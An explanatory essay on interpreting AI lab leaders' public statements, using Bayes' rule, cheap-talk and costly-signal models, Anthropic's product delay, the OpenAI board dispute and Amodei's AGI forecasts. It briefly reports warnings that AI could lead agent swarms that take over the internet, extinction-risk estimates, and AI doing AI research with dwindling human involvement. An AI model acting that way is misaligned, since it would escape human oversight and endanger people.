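# What AI lab leaders say in public, and what it shows about where their organisations are going

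## Who speaks for the AI labs, and why outsiders study what they say

AI lab leaders are the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of the companies that train the most capable AI models. In interviews, essays and posts, they say when they expect machines to match people at mental work, what their companies are trying to build, and how badly it could go. Researchers, forecasters and government officials treat these remarks as evidence of where the companies are heading, mainly because they have little other evidence. But the remarks are often vague, the speakers revise them, and two listeners can draw opposite conclusions from the same interview.

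That happened to Ilya Sutskever in November 2025. Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc., a research company that has raised $3 billion and plans no quick product releases. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling", when companies made progress mostly by adding data and computing power, and that the field was now returning to an "age of research". CTech, an Israeli technology news site, took him to mean that the industry's reliance on scaling "has hit a wall". Within days Sutskever wrote on X that scaling would keep delivering improvements and would not stall, though "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The money now going into data centres will buy very little if scaling has hit a wall, but if scaling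 only leaves something out, the next models will still be better, and the open question is what they will lack. The interview allowed both readings, since "more computing power no longer guarantees a leap" is compatible with either steady improvement or none.

### The speakers and their jobs

A chief executive answers for the whole company, including its money, its products and its dealings with governments. One of the hardest decisions at an AI company is how much computing power to buy, a year or two before knowing how much revenue it will bring in. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called this "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces", as Ghaffary and Forgash (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*. If the company buys too little, it cannot serve its customers or develop new technology, but if it buys too much,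 it may run out of money. Amodei was talking to investors at a JPMorgan event, a week before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Chief executives also have to raise money, and investors hear many of their remarks.

A chief scientist is responsible for the research, and is usually closer to the unreleased models and further from the contracts. The power that comes with the title varies. The headline of Constantin (2026), *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, refers to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In early 2025, Yann LeCun held a similar title at Meta, which was training large language models (LLMs), the technology behind products like ChatGPT. At the time, he was telling reporters that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*).

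In late 2026, Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and Pachocki is its chief scientist. Amodei still runs Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Demis Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg remains chief executive of Meta, and Alexandr Wang, who joined from the data company Scale AI in June 2025, runs its AI division. The *Financial Times* has suggested that Wang could succeed Zuckerberg, but Meta has announced no change, as Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026) notes.

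Elon Musk's xAI no longer exists as a separate company. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought it in February 2026, and in October he said that the unit, by then called SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Michael Nicolls is the unit's president. Many of the same news stories quote Jensen Huang, who lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Nvidia sells most of these firms their chips.

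### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders often cannot use a company's most capable model. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release the successor to GPT-6 Astra after the new model did worse in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Companies keep their training plans at least as secret. When Patel asked Sutskever how a model might learn as efficiently as a person, Sutskever said he had opinions but would not share them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

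The division of computing power between projects may be the most revealing of these secrets, since it shows which projects a company is prioritising. It seldom becomes public, and then only late. In August 2026 Musk renamed a group chat of several hundred SpaceX engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", and told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than test scores. *The New York Times* made this public on 23 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). In the meantime, outsiders had only SpaceX's public statements to judge how it ranked its own AI work.

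Leaders sometimes volunteer figures. Hassabis has said that about half of Google DeepMind's effort goes into scaling, and *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a blog post on whether AI needs new algorithms, cites this alongside similar remarks. The figure is useful, but "effort" could mean staff, money or chips, and the split may differ for each.

Companies also keep most of their internal measurements private. Pachocki broke with that habit on 22 November 2026, in an essay proposing that developers agree on limits to the power of their models. One yardstick he suggested is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that really comes next at position i, then over a text of N tokens its average loss is

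L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e to the power L. Lower is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, Exame reported. With natural logarithms, that puts perplexity at roughly 2.7 and 2.5: the older model was about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models gained new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the loss fell below 0.8, and that he expects the next big change between 0.68 and 0.70, according to Kommersant's *Главный научный сотрудник OpenAI предложил ввести единые стандарты безопасности*. No outsider could have produced these numbers, and no outsider can check them, because the code is private. Pachocki himself conceded that companies test on different data and that the measure does not translate directly into skill at any given task.

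People outside the labs therefore rely on whatever statements they can get. The day after the story about Musk's group chat, Kalshi, which runs betting markets on future events, shared it with its followers. Governments also rely on such statements, with larger consequences. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said in a budget speech that the Commission had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected this "already next year". That November more than 70 scientists asked her to retract the claim, as RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said she had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Huang, according to The National (2025). If the group is right, three executives' remarks helped bring the Commission's forecast forward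 by about 24 years.

### Forecasts, goals, warnings and claims of achievement

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date and, ideally, a probability. Pachocki forecast in his November essay that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. His forecast has a date but no probability, and the word "could" makes it hard to prove wrong.

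A goal is a result that an organisation is working towards, whether or not it expects to achieve it. OpenAI, for example, is aiming for a "true automated AI researcher" within two years, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Missing that target would not make the statement false. Companies set targets for many reasons, so a reader who treats a goal as a forecast assumes more confidence than the speaker expressed.

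A warning describes a harm that may come unless people act. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Warnings are hard to score afterwards, because if the disaster doesn't happen, the speaker may have been wrong or people may have listened. Some warnings include forecasts. In September 2026 Amodei said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of software agents that takes over the internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so a year without such a takeover would not show whether it was right.

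A claim of achievement is a claim that something already exists. Such claims should be the easiest to check, but speakers often qualify them later. In January 2025, amid rumours that OpenAI had secretly built human-level AI, Altman posted that it had not and that the "hype is out of control again" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 he told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that many medium-sized breakthroughs were still needed, according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026).

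A single sentence can combine different kinds of statement. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote, "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace." That is both a forecast and a wish, and it matters which of them he would defend if no slowdown came.

### AGI and its relatives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but companies define it differently. Hassabis defines it as "a system that's capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and in early 2025 he thought it was probably "a handful of years away", according to Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

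When Hassabis and Altman give different dates for AGI, they may be using different definitions rather than disagreeing about the technology. A system that did most paid office, technical and manual jobs better than people, but could not come up with a new scientific theory, could meet OpenAI's definition but would fail Hassabis's. Hassabis could call a system AGI if it had every human mental ability at the level of an average adult, while OpenAI's charter would still require it to outperform people at their jobs.

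The meaning of AGI also varies within a single company. Altman has called it "a very sloppy term", as The Enlightened Spectator reports in *Artificial General Intelligence*, although a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft provided for the terms of their partnership to change once OpenAI reached AGI. He has also proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to superintelligence, according to Windows Central. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a study of leaders' statements, argues that such vagueness is useful to the industry because nobody can check a promise whose terms are unsettled. That may be so, but researchers with nothing to sell also disagree about what general intelligence is, so a loose definition is weak evidence of a motive.

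Anthropic mostly avoids the term AGI and speaks of powerful AI, meaning AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run in many copies and work on its own for long periods. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, so the company's forecast for powerful AI is not directly comparable with most forecasts for AGI.

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human abilities in every area. Altman's candidate definition is a system that could outperform any person, even one helped by AI, as US president, head of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory. Sutskever instead describes a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little at first and can learn any profession. The word has lately become a political label too. Musk renamed his AI unit SpaceXSI after President Trump called for people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of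 AI, so the "SI" is not evidence of what the unit's models can do.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, with less and less human help. Some people use the term only for the end point, where humans are no longer involved. Others use it for the whole process, which has arguably begun. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin. That ratio suggests heavy use of AI agents, but not that the research could continue without people. Pachocki credited the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation.

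### Where the words appear

Remarks get more careful review in some channels than in others. Companies do not generally publish their rules for clearing what executives say, so some of the review entries below are inferences from what the law or the format requires. The last row covers the S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public.

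| Channel | Example | Who reviews the text before release | What an error costs the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | Altman's denial on X that OpenAI had built AGI, 20 January 2025, which Fortune reported | Often nobody but the speaker | A correction and some mockery; possibly a legal case if it misled investors |
| Podcast | Sutskever's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, November 2025 | Nobody can vet a live answer, though the host may edit the recording | A clarification that fewer people may see |
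| Signed essay | Pachocki's proposal for common limits, 22 November 2026 | The author, and probably colleagues, since OpenAI published it | Standing among researchers, who can quote the exact words back |
| Company blog | Anthropic's notice that it had submitted a draft S-1, 1 June 2026 | Communications staff, and lawyers for a notice like this one | Usually a correction; for a share-sale notice, trouble with the SEC |
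| Policy submission | Anthropic's recommendations to the White House for its AI Action Plan, March 2025 | Probably policy and legal staff | The trust of officials; a knowingly false statement to a US agency can be a crime |
| Securities filing | Anthropic's S-1, public on 26 October 2026 | Executives, lawyers, auditors, banks and SEC staff | Investors can sue over important misstatements and omissions |

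Heavy review of a filing catches mistakes. The 22 banks working on Anthropic's share sale received a draft amendment to the S-1 with the wrong price range and share numbers, then a corrected version at about two in the morning, according to The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). But lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, and the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes such filings as mostly "repetitious boilerplate". An unscripted podcast answer is closer to what the speaker thinks that day, but the company may not stand behind it.

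A careless post also carries more legal risk when the company has public shareholders. US securities law covers misleading statements to investors in any medium. In 2018 Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle SEC charges over his tweets about taking the company private. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, while OpenAI has not yet done so. A careless post about next year's models is therefore riskier now for Amodei than for Altman.

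## How much a remark should change a reader's belief

A lab leader who says a breakthrough is coming "soon" may be right, but many leaders would say the same with no breakthrough in sight, to hire engineers or reassure investors. How much a listener can learn from the word depends on how often leaders use it when it isn't true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the exact relationship.

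### Bayes' rule and a single remark

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance means one case in favour for every four against, which gives odds of 1/4, or 0.25. The rule is then:

odds after the remark = odds before the remark × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the leader makes the remark if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the leader makes it if the claim is false.

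Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is near a breakthrough, and that the lab's leader would say "soon" with probability 0.9 if it is near and 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the leader, who is best placed to know, says "soon", the reader's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability rises from 20% to 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the 0.6. If leaders who are not near a breakthrough say "soon" only 30% of the time, the ratio is 3 and belief rises to 43%. If they say it 80% of the time, belief rises only to 22%. The formula does not include sincerity, so a leader who honestly believes every year that success is close has the same ratio as one who says so every year without believing it.

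An admission of slow progress can be much stronger evidence. Leaders avoid such admissions whether or not they are close to success, but those who are close have almost no reason to make one. Suppose a leader would admit to slow progress with probability 0.05 if the lab were near a breakthrough and 0.3 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1/6, so the odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.042, and the reader's belief that a breakthrough is near drops from 20% to about 4%.

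Silence is evidence too. With these figures, a leader near a breakthrough avoids the subject 5% of the time and other leaders do so 10% of the time, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the reader's belief from 20% to 11%. Before the leader speaks, the reader should expect "soon" with probability 66%, an admission with probability 25% and silence with probability 9%. Weighted by those probabilities, the three possible later beliefs average exactly 20%. The average must always equal the starting belief, so a reader who would count every possible response as evidence for a breakthrough has made a mistake.

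### Zuckerberg's admission to his staff

Real admissions are messy. On 2 July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta employees at an internal town hall that over at least the past four months the development of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Paul and Rozen's *Exclusive-Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* describes a recording of the meeting that Reuters heard. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Tells Meta Employees AI Agents Are Advancing Slower Than Expected* called the remark a rare admission from an executive who was spending as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure that year.

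The remark looks like a statement against interest, one that harms the speaker's commercial or personal position if people believe it. Shareholders who believed it might ask what the $145 billion was for, and employees might ask why Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce in May and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams. Zuckerberg was also speaking to staff rather than the market, although the chief executive of a company that size must know that recordings leak.

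But he said this while explaining a reorganisation that he conceded had not been as "clean" as it could have been, and slow technology is a more comfortable explanation than poor judgement. He said executives had been "super optimistic" about tools like Anthropic's Claude Code when they planned the changes in January and February. He also said he expected Meta to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, Paul and Rozen reported. A leader defending a troubled reorganisation might blame slow agents with probability 0.2 even if a breakthrough were near, and 0.4 if it weren't. With those figures the ratio is 0.5 rather than 1/6, and a reader who started at 20% should end at 11% rather than 4%.

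It is also unclear whether the remark was about Meta's agents or agents in general. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected* took him to mean Meta's own. The Reuters account describes agents in general, and the tool he singled out belongs to another company. If he meant Meta's agents, the remark suggests that Meta is behind and is weak evidence about other companies. If he meant agents in general, it is evidence about the whole industry, though from someone who sees only his own company's unreleased work. Either way, he was comparing progress with an expectation he called super optimistic, so agents could have improved a great deal over those four months and still disappointed him.

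Zuckerberg sounded more optimistic in public than he had at the town hall. Three weeks after it, *'Call us whatever the hell you want'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described him launching an "AI optimism blitz" amid a backlash. At the end of the month, *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta's cash flow was falling while he was writing op-eds about superintelligence. The op-eds and the town hall don't strictly conflict, since someone can be disappointed by the past four months and hopeful about the next ten years. But Zuckerberg would probably have published optimistic op-eds whether agents were doing well or badly, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Despite its complications, the remark to staff is better evidence about how agents were doing in the first half of 2026.

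### When several leaders agree

When journalists report that several lab leaders now expect the same thing, as they often do, each additional leader should count only to the extent that they reached the view independently. Suppose three leaders say "soon" about the field as a whole, each with a ratio of 1.5. If their views are independent, the ratios multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, and a reader who started at 20% should move to about 46%. If the second and third leaders would have repeated whatever the first one said, their remarks add nothing, and the reader should move only to about 27%, as after the first remark alone.

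Most real cases fall somewhere in between. A reader can value the second remark by asking how probable it was once the first leader had spoken. Perhaps the second leader would now say "soon" with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false, which gives a ratio of about 1.12. If the same holds for the third leader, the combined ratio for all three remarks is about 1.87 and belief reaches 32%. The second and third remarks together add five percentage points, whereas independent remarks would have added 19.

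Lab leaders read the same papers, see the same public test results and hire one another's staff. They also share incentives, which can lead them to agree even when they have no common evidence. If they are all raising money, for example, they all have a reason to sound optimistic. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that Ursula von der Leyen had relied on Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang for the forecast in her 2025 budget speech. Amodei and Altman ran companies that needed investors to believe in rapid progress, and Huang sold chips to such companies. Anyone who treated the three as independent witnesses would have counted much of the same evidence, and the same incentive, three times.

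A remark should change a reader's belief less when the speaker has made it before. When Yann LeCun dismissed scaling in early 2025, his employer, Meta, was spending heavily on language models. His position at Meta made the remark surprising, and therefore stronger evidence than support for scaling would have been. But he had been arguing the point for years, so listeners learned almost nothing new from another interview in which he repeated it.

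### Why cheap talk is vague

The examples so far have taken the probability of a false "soon" as given. Game theory offers an explanation for it. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off, whether or not it is true. The standard model is from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and corrected the proof.

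A case with simple numbers shows why. Let θ measure how close a lab is to a breakthrough, from 0 (very far) to 1 (imminent), and suppose that an investor considers every value equally likely. The leader knows θ. After hearing the leader, the investor chooses a level of investment y on the same scale. The investor wants y to match the truth, and the leader wants it to be higher by an amount b, the bias:

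investor's payoff = −(y − θ)²

leader's payoff = −(y − θ − b)²

If b = 0.05, a leader wants investors to believe a figure 0.05 above the true one, so investors cannot rely on exact figures. If they did, a leader whose true figure was 0.50 would claim 0.55. Investors who understood this would subtract 0.05, so the leader would claim 0.60, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

Vague categories can stay credible even when a leader wants to exaggerate, because exaggerating means moving up a whole category, which may raise investors' estimates more than the leader wants. Suppose the leader can say "far off", "some way off" or "soon", and investors take these to mean 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1, where higher numbers mean sooner. Investors do best by choosing the midpoint of the category they hear. A leader whose true value is 0.40 would like them to act as if it were 0.45. If the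 leader honestly says "some way off", they choose 0.30, which is 0.15 too low. If the leader says "soon", they choose 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, so the leader does better by being honest.

The boundaries have to fall in particular places. A leader whose true value lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, so the leader's preferred investment must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If aᵢ is one boundary and the neighbouring ones are aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ₊₁, then

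(aᵢ₋₁ + 2aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/4 = aᵢ + b

which rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.05 the difference is 0.2, so three ranges have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which add up to 1 when w is about 0.13. A fourth range would not fit, because the added widths alone would total 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. In general, N ranges fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

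| Bias b | Most ranges the leader can distinguish | Where they lie | Reduction in the investor's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Widths grow from 0.02 to 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0–0.30, 0.30–1 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1 | 0% |

Cheap talk can thus be quite informative. A leader with a bias of 0.10 can credibly send only two distinct messages, yet the investor's error falls by 63%. However, the table shows the best case. There is always another equilibrium in which investors ignore everything the leader says and the leader, knowing this, may say anything.

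The model also helps explain why admissions are more informative than boasts. When the leader wants to raise investors' estimates, the top range is the widest. With b = 0.05, "soon" covers more than half of all possibilities and "far off" covers an eighth, so someone who hears "far off" learns fairly precisely where the lab stands.

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for lab leaders. In the model the leader speaks once, but Altman and Amodei speak almost every week, and a false "soon" this year could damage their credibility next year. That should make them more careful than the model predicts, but how much more depends on when the truth comes out. If a forecast runs to 2030 and the funding round closes in March, the loss of reputation comes too late to matter much. The model also assumes that investors know the leader's bias, b, exactly. Real listeners have to guess it, and "soon"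 means something different from a leader with a bias of 0.01 than from one with a bias of 0.25.

Leaders also speak to several audiences at once. A chief executive may want investors to think that powerful systems are close and regulators to think they are far away, but both groups hear the same public statements. The leader also doesn't know θ with certainty, since nobody knows how far away a breakthrough is.

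Finally, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that most theory falls into two camps. In one, people can withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, which follows Crawford and Sobel, they can lie without penalty. Lab leaders are somewhere between the two, because they can lie, but a lie may lead to a lawsuit or an embarrassing leak. Lying in a securities filing is riskier still.

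### What makes a signal costly

Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market deals with messages that do cost something. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the productive worker 0.5 and the unproductive worker 1, perhaps because he finds studying harder. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units, and 1 to everyone else. The productive worker gets the education because, after paying 0.75 for it, he ends up with 1.25 instead of 1. The unproductive worker doesn't, because he would pay 1.5 and end up with only 0.5. Employers can therefore use education to identify productive workers, even if the courses teach nothing useful.

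The signal works because the cost differs between the two workers. If education cost both of them 0.5 a unit, both would get it and employers would learn nothing from it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, builds on Spence's point to argue that generative AI threatens such signals by making them much easier to produce. A polished cover letter used to show some knowledge and effort, but anyone can now get one in seconds.

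A costly signal is good evidence for a claim when a company would rarely send it if the claim were false. Meta's plan to spend $145 billion is better evidence of what Zuckerberg expects from AI than his op-eds are, because a company that privately thought the technology was stalling would be reluctant to spend that much. But the spending isn't evidence for any particular date, and a company that merely feared falling behind its rivals might spend just as much.

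Promises about safety are harder to assess, since outsiders often can't see whether a company is keeping them. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave better. She asks how easily a company could send the signal without behaving ethically. She also notes that a company can send easy signals without changing its behaviour, but may not survive the competition if it sends more demanding ones.

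### Four ways to pay for a promise

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to AI companies is *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in October 2023. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they back down or fail to deliver. This differs from Spence's idea because it includes promises that harm a company only if it breaks them. The report is mainly for governments, but one of its three case studies concerns companies that release large language models. It describes four mechanisms for sending costly signals.

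Tying hands means making a commitment publicly, so that breaking it would be embarrassing or worse. The report's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. The company faces a penalty only if it breaks the commitment, so the commitment is credible only if the penalty would exceed the gain from breaking it.

Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as large investments in facilities for testing AI systems. The company can't get this money back by changing its mind, but it can still ignore the test results.

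Installment costs fall due in the future. The report's examples include sustained verification of AI systems and tools that track the chips in data centres. The signal lasts as long as the sender keeps bearing these costs, and observers can notice when the sender stops.

The sender bears reducible costs up front but can recover them over time, depending on what it does next. The report mentions investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand. A company might spend heavily on these models and later earn the money back from hospitals or banks that need to explain their decisions.

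Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the same four categories to ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems that also seem to apply to companies. First, the gain from breaking a promise may grow until it far exceeds the penalty. An insincere state could accept the losses its signals involved, wait until it had an overwhelming advantage, and then break its word. Likewise, an AI company that expected its next model to be worth a trillion dollars might accept a great deal of embarrassment over a broken promise. Second, intentions change. A sincere signal from one group of leaders may reveal little about what their successors will intend, or what the same leaders will intend once they have more power.

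### Was Anthropic's delay a signal or good marketing?

The passage that made the report famous compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic already had its own model, Claude, but held it back until another company had released something similarly capable. The report described this as a deliberate decision not to turn the technology into a product, made "to avoid stoking the flames of AI hype" (Orland, 2023). It classed the business Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and treated the delay as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have encouraged among OpenAI's rivals.

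One objection is that the delay was also good marketing. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and a story about restraint helps it recruit researchers, win cautious corporate customers and impress officials. If it recovers its money that way, the net cost of the delay looks smaller, and a company that cared nothing for safety might have made the same choice.

A signal can benefit its sender and still be informative. In Spence's model, productive workers also gain from their education. The delay is evidence that Anthropic is unusually careful if a less careful company would have found it less attractive. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Anthropic is or isn't unusually careful. If a careful company would delay with probability 0.5 and a less careful one with probability 0.2, the ratio is 2.5, and belief in Anthropic's carefulness rises from 50% to 71%. If the delay's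 marketing value raises the less careful company's probability to 0.4, the ratio is 1.25 and belief rises only to 56%, so the evidence is considerably weaker but still counts for something.

The lower ratio seems too harsh for 2022. Nobody then knew how much a reputation for caution would be worth, while the advantage of being first was easy to imagine and turned out to be enormous. Other explanations for the delay, such as a product that wasn't ready or too few chips to serve the public, would lower the ratio again. A similar delay today would be weaker evidence, since every company has now seen that a reputation for caution can attract customers. The 2022 delay is evidence about the people who ran Anthropic then, when it was a small private company.

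### The dispute on OpenAI's board

Altman objected to the comparison. In an email that *The New York Times* saw and Futurism summarised, he complained that Toner's paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. He was right in terms of likelihood ratios. Directors usually defend their companies, so outsiders will assume that a director who criticises hers has good reason. Toner was writing as a CSET researcher, but readers would still have thought of her as an OpenAI director.

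The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Toner said in May 2024 that matters had come to a head after the paper appeared, but she described a much longer history. After years of such behaviour, she said, the four directors who voted him out had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She testified in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the firing had no single cause (Fortune, 2026). Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had a pattern of misleading the board. One instance, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, was a false account of whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. The jury sided with Altman against Musk (KTVU, *Live updates*), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

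Ilya Sutskever's testimony also suggests that the crisis had deeper causes than the paper. He thought it odd for a director to publish such an article, and at one point he supported removing Toner from the board. Weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman, which he had been considering for at least a year. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, argued that the paper was a pretext, because expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority that he could have used to appoint friendly directors. That fits what is known about the votes, but it doesn't rule out Altman's stated reason. A chief executive facing a federal investigation could sincerely dislike the paper and also see that removing Toner would help him.

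The episode also tested one of OpenAI's own signals, the board's power to fire Altman, which he had often cited as a reason for governments to trust the company. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, called it a costly signal in a late-November interview with Axios (2023) and said, "We will find out whether that's relevant." By then the board had fired Altman, most of the staff had threatened to leave, and he had returned to his job within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Officials who had been reassured by the board's power over Altman now had good reason to rely on it less.

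## Turning a vague forecast into a testable claim

Nobody can work out a likelihood ratio for a claim that is too vague to be true or false. The remedy is to operationalise the claim, which means restating it so that observers can agree whether it came true. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. His analysis has five steps: collecting the wordings, putting a probability on them, defining the capability and a deadline, working out what should happen earlier, and comparing that with measured trends.

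### Collecting the wordings

The forecast began as an aside in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei (2024) wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He then dropped the question of timing, because the essay was about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. The Decoder concluded in *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* that he had no clear timeline.

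Anthropic (2025) told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March 2025 that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", in its recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan. In a blog post about the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay, though Amodei had written nothing so definite. The post's forecast was also firmer than the submission's, with "we expect" in place of "could", and its window left out most of 2027. Greenblatt spotted the mismatch and called it strange.

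The submission also states flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thought this implied a probability of perhaps 80% by that date, and so probably a fairly high probability by mid-2027. He added that someone could believe the statement and still put only about 25% on early 2027.

The definition became slightly easier to meet as the timing became firmer. In the essay, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and its developer can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the submission, it needs only abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, and the list of properties doesn't include the number of copies or their speed.

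Amodei went back to hedging in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out. He saw "a decent chance" of the early date and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few years. Near the start of the essay, he warned that nothing in it was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

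Journalists treated these hedges differently. Fortune (2026) reported that, in his view, AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". Another Fortune (2026) article, published the same day, kept the hedge and wrote that such systems "may materialize" that soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief". Glenn Lockwood's website lists Amodei's 2024 remark as a date for superintelligence, a word Amodei did not use in his definition. A reader who saw only such summaries could easily think Amodei had promised much more than he had.

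In June 2026, in an essay calling for binding regulation of AI, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. (Scaling laws describe how models improve predictably with more computing power and data.)

| Text | Wording | When events could first count clearly against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | Never, because "could" allows any later date |
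| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Never, for the same reason |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
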